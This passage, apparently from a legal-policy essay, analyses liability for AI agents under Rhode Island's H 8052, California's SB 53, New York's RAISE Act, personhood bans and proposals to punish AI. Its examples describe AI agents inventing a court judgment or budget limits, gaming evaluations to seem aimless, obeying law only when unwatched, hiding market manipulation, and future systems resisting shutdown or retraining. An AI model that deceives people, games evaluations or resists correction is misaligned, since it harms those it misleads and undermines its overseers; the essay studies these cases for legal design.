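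- Neither the user nor any business that had modified the system intended that conduct or brought it about through negligence.

The bill would not apply to defamation. The words "adult" and "of sound mind" matter because the law judges young children more leniently and can excuse people with severe mental illness from crimes. Without those words, a developer could argue that its agent should be judged as leniently as a young child.

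A court can apply the part about negligence by comparing what the agent did with what a careful person would have done. Intentional torts are harder because they have a mental element, so the bill uses a presumption. The jury first decides whether a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would more likely than not have had the relevant state of mind. If so, the jury presumes that the AI system had it too. This is a form of the ascribed intention that Ayres and Balkin propose, but it starts from what a person would have been thinking instead of from foreseeable consequences.

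The developer may try to rebut the presumption. In American federal courts, a party facing a presumption normally has to produce some evidence against it, but the other side still has to persuade the jury. H 8052 would instead require jurors to find that the system had the state of mind unless the developer persuaded them that it did not, so an undecided jury would find for the injured person. A separate clause bars the defence that AI systems "are incapable of having mental states".

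The bill also gives developers two absolute defences. A developer escapes liability by proving that its system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The developer also escapes liability by proving a "capabilities failure", in which the system performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be a wrong if a human did it. For example, a translation agent might misread an obscure idiom that a competent translator could also have misread.

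The presumption covers torts but not crimes. Someone who relied on a crime would have to argue that imagining an adult in the AI system's place also means imagining that adult's state of mind. Most crimes that injure someone are also torts, so this gap would seldom matter.

### An agent that lies to collect a debt

Suppose a roofing company uses an AI agent to collect unpaid invoices and tells it to be polite but persistent. A café owner refuses to pay $6,000 for repairs the roofers never made. The agent has the whole file, which mentions no lawsuit. It emails her that the company won a court judgment against her on May 3 and that an officer will come on Friday to seize her equipment. She pays, then learns there was no judgment. The roofing company has since gone bankrupt, so she sues the agent's developer.

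Fraud requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and meant the debtor to rely on it. She must also have reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A human collector who had read the file and then invented a dated court judgment would almost certainly have known it was false and meant to frighten her into paying. The jury would therefore presume the same of the AI agent.

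She would probably also have to show that the roofers were not to blame. If they had told the agent to say whatever worked, they would have intended the lie, and the bill would give her no claim against the developer. She would also have no claim against it if they had carelessly ignored a month of complaints about similar threats. Ordinary negligence law can divide the damages between two careless businesses, but H 8052 would free the developer entirely, which would give its lawyers good reason to blame its own customer.

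The developer could not rely on the defence based on a human standard of care, because competent debt collectors do not invent court judgments. The developer also could not defend the agent's hallucination of a judgment as a capabilities failure, because that defence covers only conduct that would not be a wrong if a human did it, and a human who invented a judgment in this way would have committed fraud.

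Hallucination is more useful to the developer as a rebuttal. If the agent neither knew its statement was false nor was reckless about whether it was true, there was no fraud. The café owner would then have to rely on negligence, which often does not cover purely financial losses. Her case could depend on whether the developer can persuade the jury that the agent lacked the state of mind fraud requires.

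The bill would work badly for the Hugging Face break-in. It imposes strict liability only if the user was not negligent, and OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. Read literally, the bill would let OpenAI escape strict liability by proving that it was negligent. Hugging Face could then sue for negligence and use OpenAI's evidence.

### The 2025 version and what happened to both bills

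The year before, Carson had introduced a narrower bill, H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Its presumption and its clause on mental states were almost the same.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them | Any AI system |
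| Who can claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| What the user must not have done | Intended the conduct, or been able to anticipate it | Intended the conduct, or caused it by negligence |
| What the two defences defeat | Strict liability only | All liability, including for ordinary negligence |

The dental practice that lost its X-rays was using the agent itself, so only the 2026 bill could have helped it. The 2026 bill's wording about users is also better, because under H 5224 a developer would have escaped liability if the user could reasonably have anticipated what the system did. News reports of agents lying would have made later lies easier to anticipate, so developers would have been liable less often as their products' faults became better known.

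The change to the defences is a mistake. In the earlier example, the patient's blood results contained a pattern that no competent clerk would have noticed, but the developer had skipped a routine test that would have revealed the agent's weakness. At present she can sue the developer for negligence. H 8052 was meant to help injured people, but it would have taken away that claim because the agent had done as well as a human. The defences also still refer to a "covered model", a term that H 5224 defined and H 8052 does not, so a court would have to guess which systems they protect.

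Neither bill became law. A House committee held the first for further study on February 11, 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee did the same with its companion on March 18 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records a March 26, 2026 recommendation to hold the second bill for further study. The legislature finished its session on June 11, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI, crypto* (2026) lists the second bill among those that failed.

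### TechNet's objection and the supporters' case

The trade association TechNet (2026) urged the House committee to remove the presumption. It argued that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose, and generate outputs from statistical patterns in their training data. It said that applying human mental states to them would create "an unworkable legal fiction" and make intentional torts far easier to prove. Gilrein (2025), the association's director for the northeastern states, had objected that the earlier bill conflated negligence with intentional torts and crimes, which require a different state of mind.

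If Keshet is right about language models, the presumption is a fiction. Courts presume that a properly posted letter arrived because most letters do. They could not defend a presumption that an AI system knew something in the same way if no AI system had ever known anything. But a court may have other reasons for a fiction, as corporate law shows.

The objection that the fiction is unworkable is weaker. Jurors would ask what a person who did these things would have been thinking, as they already do in fraud trials. TechNet is more persuasive when it points out that a general-purpose model performs too many functions for any single human standard of care to apply. A court could usually apply the standard for the task at hand, such as debt collection, but that will not work for tasks that no human does, such as reading every file on a company's network in a minute.

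TechNet also argues that holding developers liable regardless of how careful they were removes their incentive to invest in safety. Shavell's analysis implies the opposite, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money whenever it prevents one.

Supporters of the two bills made their main argument before TechNet objected to the fiction. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil* (2025), Weil supported H 5224 on the principle that victims should have recourse when an AI system does something that would make a human liable. He thinks that a user who could not have anticipated the harm should not have to pay for it, and that negligence law would often let the developer escape liability as well because it focuses on specific precautions. A Rhode Island General Assembly press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), likewise presents the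 bill as a remedy for accidental harms that no user intended.

This argument answers TechNet because it does not require AI systems to have mental states. Whether or not the agent knew anything, the café owner lost $6,000 to a lie that would have been fraud if a clerk had told it, and the developer is the one that can make its agent less likely to lie.

Rose (2026), a member of a Rhode Island privacy group, compared AI systems to employees. A company can be liable for what its human staff do wrong, so Rose argued that replacing staff with an AI system should not let anyone escape liability. Rose overstates the problem by claiming that AI vendors cannot be sued at all, since people can already bring negligence and product claims. The comparison also supports a different rule from the one in the bill. The roofing company is in the position of the employer, while the developer is more like the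 college that trained the clerk, and colleges are not liable for their graduates' frauds.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) made the related argument against the bill that developers have little knowledge of or control over how other businesses use their models. But unlike a college, which cannot quickly retrain all its graduates, the developer of a hosted agent can update every copy, so the college comparison favors the developer less than it might seem.

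### Proving that this agent did not know

H 8052 bars the general defence that AI systems cannot have mental states, but still lets a developer try to prove that its system lacked a particular state of mind on a particular occasion.

Some of the evidence would not concern machine minds. Suppose the logs show that one of the roofers mistakenly saved another customer's court judgment in the café owner's file. A human collector who read the file would have believed the judgment was against the café owner, so the presumption of knowledge would not arise.

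The developer could also rerun the case 1,000 times, as the dental practice's expert could with the X-rays, but with small changes. If the agent claimed a judgment in 40 runs when the café owner refused to pay and in about as many when she had already promised to pay, the claim would look like an error. If it did so in 200 runs when she refused and 4 when she had promised, the claim would look like a way of getting money. Shkolnikov's experiment with the manager who could or could not be fooled used the same method. The developer might present evidence from inside the model too, as the Othello researchers did, to show that its internal activity did not distinguish the invented judgment from a real one.

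The dispute about AI minds returns if the developer calls Keshet as an expert witness. Keshet could testify that this model makes no choices and therefore did not intend to deceive anyone. The café owner's lawyer would object that the same argument applies to every language model, so the bill bars it. The developer could answer that the bill bars only claims about AI systems in general, and that language models of this design have no mental states even if some other kind of AI system might.

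Both readings are plausible. If the judge excludes the testimony, the café owner wins whether or not AI agents have intentions. If the judge admits it, the bill is neither neutral nor stable, because jurors have to decide what counts as knowing something. A jury that answered correctly would find for the developer if AI agents have no mental states, and for the café owner if this one knew it was lying, even though the email would have cost her $6,000 either way.

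Because the developer bears the burden of persuasion, a jury that is unsure whether an AI system has intentions must find against the developer. Many jurors will be unsure, since philosophers have not settled the question. This makes verdicts more consistent, but two juries could still reach opposite verdicts about the same model.

A legislature could prevent this by making the presumption conclusive, so that an AI agent's conduct would satisfy the mental element of the tort whenever a person who did the same thing in the same circumstances would have had the relevant state of mind. That rule would be neutral, and Weil's principle would justify it whether or not AI agents have minds.

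Its disadvantage is that people and language models make different mistakes. A person who cites a nonexistent judgment, complete with a date and case number, is nearly always lying, because people rarely make up such details by accident, but language models often do. A conclusive rule would therefore treat many of their errors as fraud. That seems tolerable if the developer only has to compensate the person its product misled, but much less so if a finding of fraud also brings punitive damages, which H 8052 does not mention.

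A better solution would be to keep the rebuttal but limit the evidence. The developer could show what information the agent had, what it did and how its conduct changed when the circumstances changed, but would not be allowed to offer a theory of whether such systems have minds. The developer could then distinguish an error from a lie by experiment, and the result would not depend on whether AI systems have minds.

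### Crimes "committed by a human" in California and New York

California and New York have enacted a similar comparison with a human, but they use it to decide which dangers a developer must prepare for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model evading its developer's or user's control; or certain conduct without meaningful human oversight.

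That conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft includes theft by false pretense, so the lie to the café owner is the right kind of conduct, but the loss is far too small. About 170,000 customers would have to lose $6,000 each to bring the total above $1 billion, and lawyers could still dispute whether so many separate emails were a single incident.

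Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same definition but requires the report within 72 hours. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

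Neither statute has a presumption like the one in Rhode Island's H 8052, so neither explains how to choose the imagined human's state of mind. Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant opens a valve, and the gas kills 60 workers. It would be murder if a human had opened the valve in order to kill them, but probably not if he had misread a gauge. Under H 8052, the jury would infer the human's state of mind from the agent's actions and circumstances, and a regulator in California could sensibly do the same.

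New York's original text covered a wider range of crimes. *RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes its definition of "critical harm", which included conduct that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human had committed it. The definition also required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, so a leak that killed 60 workers would have been too small. But a plant operator who ignored an alarm and killed 100 people could be guilty of manslaughter, so the original definition would probably have covered an AI agent that did the same. The amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), which does not list manslaughter.

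According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. That definition may still cover different conduct in each state. In New York, a person can commit assault by recklessly injuring someone, while in California recklessness is not enough. If each state applies its own criminal law, a risk that an AI agent will recklessly injure 60 people could count as catastrophic in New York but not in California.

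These gaps matter less than they would in a lawsuit. Many of the precautions a developer would take against an agent deliberately opening the valve also prevent it from opening the valve by mistake. The cyberattack category doesn't require imagining a human in the AI's place. In both states, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, whatever crime it resembles.

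The definitions work equally well whether or not AI systems have intentions. They rely on the state of mind of an imagined human, and no clause lets a developer rebut this with evidence about the model's own state of mind. The duties exist because thousands of people might be hurt, whether by a malfunction or a plot. The RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A developer might try to describe its own model as such a factor, but the Act creates no claim for damages, so the argument would arise mainly in suits under other laws.

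### Experiments on purposeful behavior

Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh several factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Their experiments looked for autonomy, persistence in a goal, and initiative, which courts already rely on to infer intention in people. A burglar who finds the front door locked and comes back with a crowbar shows persistence, and jurors don't need access to his thoughts to conclude that he meant to get in.

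To test persistence, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a web server while its tools kept failing. They varied the order and severity of the failures at random over fifty trials and logged the agent's reasoning. The agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. They think small repairs were then useless, so the agent had to try a completely different approach. But the fifty trials were divided among the levels of severity, so chance may explain part of the difference.

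In several trials that were counted as giving up, the agent had written a complete program that the damaged environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare this to the law on attempted crimes, under which a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket still intended to steal.

In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to pay little, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that appeared in neither agent's instructions.

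The agents also deceived each other by inventing budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had suggested these tactics. Gervais and Nay conclude that such misrepresentation is a predictable result of telling an agent to get the best deal.

The invented budgets resemble the invented judgment, but they do not show that an agent knew it was lying. Human negotiators often say that their budget is fixed, so a model trained on their writing may say the same because that phrase usually comes next in such conversations. To test this, an experimenter could let the seller see the buyer's real budget in half the sessions. If the buyer stopped inventing limits when the seller could check them, imitation would be a much less likely explanation. An AI coding tool built and ran both experiments and was the first to evaluate the results, so a court would want a person to check how it had classified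 the agents' behavior.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about humans. Gervais and Nay argue that if a company knows agents behave this way and still sends one to negotiate without safeguards, it may be consciously disregarding a risk. If it refuses to run such tests when it easily could, a court might treat its ignorance as deliberate. If the roofing company's developer had seen agents invent budgets in its own tests, it could hardly claim to be surprised when one lied. This use of the results does not depend on whether the agents meant to deceive anyone.

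### Scoring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a more general measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators test a system with planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and interruptions, then score its behavior from 0 to 4 on five dimensions and average the scores. The scores below are for the debt-collection agent, first as the roofers used it and then with its memory of earlier sessions removed.

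| Dimension | What the evaluator looks for | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Behavior directed at a stable goal | 4 | 4 |
| Foresight | Anticipation of later consequences | 2 | 2 |
| Volition | Steps that nobody asked for | 3 | 3 |
| Temporal commitment | Keeping to a plan over time and after interruptions | 4 | 1 |
| Coherence | Steps and explanations that fit together | 3 | 3 |
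| Average | | 3.2 | 2.6 |

An average from 3.0 up to 3.6 puts a system at level 3, and one from 2.0 up to 3.0 puts it at level 2. The highest level is 4. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level, and developers to lower the level where the risks are high, for example by limiting a system's memory or the number of steps it plans ahead. In their example, a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, so the lawyer might have to approve every important clause.

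This is a sensible way to decide how closely to supervise a system, because an agent that pursues a goal for weeks can do more damage than one that forgets it every evening, but it is a poor way to decide whether an agent intended a particular act. Removing the collection agent's memory lowers it by a whole level, but it could still have told the lie, which took a single email. An agent that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would also average 3.2, even though foresight matters most when a court asks whether someone knew what would happen.

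A score describes how a system tends to behave, and courts are wary of similar evidence about people. American prosecutors generally cannot prove that a man lied on a particular occasion by showing that he is a dishonest person. A developer that used a low score to rebut Rhode Island's presumption would be making the same kind of argument in its own defense, and the score would not show whether this agent had read that there was no judgment.

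The test measures only behavior, so no score would settle the dispute about AI minds. Keshet could accept a score of 4 on every dimension and still deny that the system intends anything. Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality as a pattern of behavior and leave consciousness and moral agency aside.

They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, that human evaluators may score the same behavior differently, and that a system might simulate intentional behavior during an evaluation. If courts began to use the scores, a developer that expected lawsuits would instead want its agent to seem forgetful and aimless during the test, while still working persistently for customers.

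## Legal duties, legal status and punishment for the system itself

Rhode Island's bills would have made developers liable for what their AI agents did, without giving the agents any legal duties. Lawyers have suggested giving AI agents themselves legal duties, making them legal persons and even punishing them, while several US states have passed laws against AI personhood.

### Agents designed to obey the law

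Suppose a mayor tells the city's AI agent to find everyone who signed a petition against him and delay their building permits. A human clerk might refuse, because officials may not punish people for petitioning. An agent built only to be loyal would delay the permits whenever nobody was likely to find out. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such a system an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only when that serves its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

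They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those it imposes on people, and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent would then be a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat what the agent does as the agent's own actions and judge them against its duties. The agent would not need any rights. Infants, by contrast, have many rights and few duties.

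O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers don't need to translate a few statutes into code, as earlier writers imagined, because language models can already read statutes, look up cases and reason about both. Under their proposal, an AI agent could take some legal risks, as people do, rather than obey every law perfectly. Its most important duties would come from criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law.

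The agent has no money to pay a fine, so enforcement falls on humans. *Law-Following AI* (2025) suggests fines and tort liability for people who build or use AI henchmen. Anyone who wants to deploy an agent for high-stakes work, especially in government, would first have to show that it follows the law. The case for this requirement is strongest in government because officials and states are often immune from lawsuits, so the mayor's victims might recover nothing afterwards.

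Many of these duties have a mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues answer first that the law's mental terms may refer to functions. An intention, for example, may largely be a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it, and developers already train such dispositions into their models. They add that lawmakers need not settle the matter, because the aim is to protect people, and they list several kinds of evidence a court could use:

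- The agent "knows" whatever information it received while doing the task.
- Its instructions and its training are evidence of what it intends.
- Its written reasoning may show that it expected a result, though reasoning that looks innocent proves less, because models do not always write down what led to their answers.
- Researchers who study models' internal workings may one day be able to tell whether a model foresaw a consequence and favored it.

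The rule about received information is easy to apply but harsh. It treats an agent that has read a 900-page file as knowing every line, even if the agent made no use of page 612. That is tolerable in a rule about what the agent should check, but much less so in an accusation of fraud.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest leaving out the mental element. Under the Model Penal Code, a business commits an offence if it makes a false written statement to obtain property, and knows the statement is false or is reckless about it. A parallel rule for AI agents could forbid the false statement regardless of what the agent knew. If a furniture shop's agent described a pine table as solid oak because the supplier's catalogue did, it would break this rule, even though an honest salesman would have written the same thing. Another version avoids this result by applying only if a reasonable person with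 the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. The agent would then break the rule only if, say, it had also read an invoice for pine.

A court could apply that version without deciding whether the agent has a mind. It also suits an agent working out what it may do. The furniture agent, for example, has to check whether the table is oak before it writes its description, but it doesn't have to examine its own intentions.

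Duties that depend on someone else's motive are more difficult. The city may lawfully delay a permit because the drawings are incomplete, but not because the applicant signed a petition. The agent has what it needs to refuse if the mayor says the petition is his reason, but not if he sends only forty names and the word "delay". A law-following agent in government would therefore have to ask for a lawful ground before delaying anything, as human clerks should.

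O'Keefe and colleagues consider the objection that AI systems are tools, and nobody imposes duties on a knife. They reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Others worry that duties for machines would let humans escape blame. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that humans would have a new duty to make sure their agents follow the law, and that without it a company could replace an employee who must obey the law with an agent that has no such obligation.

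A more disturbing objection is that enslaved people are the clearest historical examples of beings with duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reject slavery as a model. They leave open whether AI systems might one day deserve protection, and they concede that it may prove hard to withhold rights indefinitely from agents that have become important to society. They would impose duties on an agent because it can reason about the law and change what it does. That reason applies whether or not the agent has intentions, but it would not justify denying rights to an agent that had interests of its own.

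The proposal also depends on the laws being worth obeying. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the legitimacy of democratically passed laws. In a dictatorship, the same agent would help the police find dissidents.

### Electronic persons

A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies and cities are legal persons, and courts have treated ships as persons for some purposes. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, distinguishes two main theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything to which the law gives rights or duties is a legal person, so almost anything could be one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a collection of particular rights and liabilities, and an entity can have some without the others.

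The agents O'Keefe and colleagues describe might already count as persons under the orthodox theory, because they would have duties. Jake Davis of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, likewise defines a legal person as an entity with at least one right or duty. The dispute over whether a "legal actor" is a person is therefore partly about words, though it could matter a great deal in Utah.

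In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. As Gervais and Nay recount, it also suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be given "the status of electronic persons", which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do, that a status modeled on human beings would give robots human rights, and that a status modeled on companies would require humans to direct the robot. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament called for a clarification that AI systems have no legal personality.

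Supporters of personhood want victims to have someone to sue when no owner can be found, and people who deal with an agent to know what assets could pay their claims. But if a delivery robot knocked down a pedestrian, she could recover only what the robot's own fund held, as with the "digital peculium", whereas a delivery company would usually have other assets. A legislature could require the robot to carry a million dollars of insurance, but it could require the company to carry the same policy, and then the robot's personhood would not help her.

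Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that no one could meaningfully hold such a person to account. A court can question a company's human officeholders, but an electronic person might have none. Gervais and Nay prefer attribution to humans partly because it does not imply that the system has any moral standing.

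*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, gives a different argument for legal rights, one concerned with powerful future systems whose goals conflict with people's. If humans may shut such a system down or retrain it whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking first. Rights to own property and enforce contracts would let it gain from peaceful trade, and it would lose those gains by fighting.

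Unlike the proposal for a compensation fund, this argument depends on whether the system has goals. Rights can influence a system only if it represents its own future gains and acts to secure them, at least in a functional sense. It would not have to be conscious. The right to own property would have no effect on the behavior of a system without stable goals.

### State laws against AI personhood

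Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. Its sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman. Under the law, Idaho may not grant personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects".

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature, local councils and agencies that make rules or decide cases from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor told a committee that his bill identified personhood with human beings, "and that's it", but the list does not include companies.

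Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, its new law provides that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine. As its sponsors described it, the bill would also have excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural persons". Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

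The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also counts North Dakota's 2023 law as a prohibition. But Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person".

Other states have considered similar bills:

- Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop anyone using AI to "claim legal standing or avoid accountability", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).
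- Missouri's Senate passed a bill on May 6, 2026, that would have declared AI systems non-sentient. A House committee voted it down six days later, according to FastDemocracy. Leader Publications reports that it would have made users responsible for all harm that AI causes.
- Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes". It had not left its House committee by August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.
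- In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield against criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, has the report).

A ban on AI personhood makes no claim about what AI systems are like, so it cannot turn out to be false. If researchers proved that AI agents have intentions, Idaho could still refuse them personhood, and their owners would still be liable for the harm the agents do. But a legislator who supported the ban only because they believed machines have no minds would then need another reason.

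Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. A Utah judge who held that an AI agent had broken a legal duty of its own might therefore be recognizing personhood illegally, an effect the definition's sponsor probably didn't foresee. A lawyer could answer that the definition requires both rights and obligations, so duties alone are allowed. The state could avoid the problem by instead requiring developers to build agents that follow the law.

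The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* does make a factual claim. It would bar anyone from considering an AI system to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". According to The Regulatory Review, when the bill's sponsor was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he cited the belief that humans bear God's image.

If the declaration proved false, compensation would be mostly unaffected, because the bill separately makes the owner or user responsible for harm and bars anyone from holding an AI system liable. Those clauses are based on who controls the system, so they would work just as well without the declaration. They are not especially generous to victims, though, because a developer pays only if the claimant proves negligence or a defect. Users are responsible for harm even when the system worked as intended.

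The declaration could do more damage where a claim depends on a mental state. Sentience differs from intention, but "similar traits of living beings" might cover both, since dogs appear to know and want things. Suppose the café owner who received the invented court judgment sued in Ohio and tried to prove that the agent knew it was lying. The developer could reply that state law bars the jury from considering that. If the agent did know, the developer would be using a false statement in a statute to defeat a true claim. But the declaration would help her in one respect, because the developer could not argue that the agent was an independent being whose free choice relieved the developer of liability.

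The greatest harm would be to the AI systems. If one could suffer, an Ohio court would have to treat it as unable to suffer, whatever the evidence. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems will have some inner experience within ten years. It notes that none of the state laws or bills expires or provides for a review, and recommends adding one or the other. A body such as the National Academies could trigger the review by reporting that the science had changed.

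A later legislature can repeal any of these laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in writing that they close the question permanently. Courts, however, cannot repeal them. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law, arguing that it takes away judges' power to develop the common law (Davis 2025, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*). The case was still pending in June 2026.

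### Punishing an AI system

In the earlier example of the chemical plant, an AI agent opened a valve and the gas killed 60 workers. Suppose the agent did this deliberately, to meet a production target, and the company had taken every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would compensate the families and give other companies a reason to be careful, but no court would declare that anyone had wronged the dead. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that such condemnation distinguishes a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking fine. A critic of neutral rules can say that they treat a mass killing as an accident the company has to pay for.

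Ryan Abbott, who proposed judging machines by the standard of a reasonable person, and the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch take this objection seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no human's conduct accounts for it. Convicting the machine could acknowledge the wrong done to the victims. It could also deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered its destruction.

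They then consider whether an AI system can be guilty of anything. A court could attribute a human's state of mind to the system, as it does for companies, but in a hard case no human has a guilty state of mind to attribute. A legislature could create strict liability offences, but a conviction without fault expresses very little condemnation. Their most ambitious answer is that a system could have a mental state in its own right if it guides its behavior toward a result, for example by adjusting what it does whenever the result becomes less likely. The agent at the chemical plant might meet that test if it tried a second valve after the first one jammed.

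Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that legislators should not punish AI systems at present. Punishment would require large changes to criminal law, might lead to demands for AI rights and could draw attention away from the humans involved. They prefer more modest reforms, such as wider offences for people who handle AI carelessly, a designated person responsible for each system, and civil liability.

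Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor would give up blame in such cases. In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), they imagine a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designers' best efforts. They think the agent cannot deserve punishment, but that sanctions could still deter it, because it would weigh the expected penalty against the gain from the crime. Economists have long modeled criminals this way, and a machine might fit the model better than most humans do.

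Suppose an agent could earn $40,000 by manipulating the market, regulators detect one such scheme in ten, and the fine is $500,000. The expected fine is $50,000, so an agent that maximizes profit does not manipulate the market. But if spending $5,000 to hide its trades cuts the chance of detection to one in fifty, the expected fine falls to $10,000. The agent then manipulates the market, because its expected profit is $25,000.

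This scheme doesn't require a court to decide whether the agent deserves punishment, and it works on any system that responds to expected penalties, whether or not that response involves a real intention. But such an agent is an AI henchman in O'Keefe's sense. It obeys only when it gains by obeying, and the sanction gives it a reason to learn to hide violations. A regulator who can influence how developers train the agent would do better to demand one that refuses to manipulate markets however much it could gain.

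### Whether people blame AI systems

Philosophers often say that it makes no sense to blame a robot. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested whether other people agree. Their 513 participants read about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a company or an AI-controlled robot, depending on the participant, and the harm either occurred or did not. Participants judged how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it had been reckless or had wanted to do harm.

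The answers were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent. Stuart and Kneer wondered whether people meant only figuratively that the robot "knew" about the risk, but most participants didn't choose that weaker description when they were given the chance. However, while people usually blame a human more when a risk ends badly, they blamed the robot less. Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants sensed the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame.

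Their other experiment, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), suggests that this danger is real. They told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new fertilizer, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more sophisticated it seemed, the more readily people called it reckless and blamed it, and the less they blamed its user. Some jurors would therefore probably be convinced by the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, which is a reason to support California's ban on it.

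Later studies changed the design, so they extend these findings more than they replicate them. In a 2024 paper, Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were again quite willing to hold the machine responsible, and they partly excused the humans. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. People wanted to punish automated agents although they attributed hardly any mental states to them. They also doubted that punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved, and they did not want the agents to own the assets needed to pay a fine.

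The experiments give conflicting results on whether people blame machines because they think machines have guilty minds. All of them used short invented stories, and the 2021 studies came before most people had talked to a chatbot. Surveys also cannot show that an AI system was actually reckless. The studies do support the prediction that victims will want someone to condemn the machine and may find a law that ignores this wish inadequate.

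### If AI systems did have intentions

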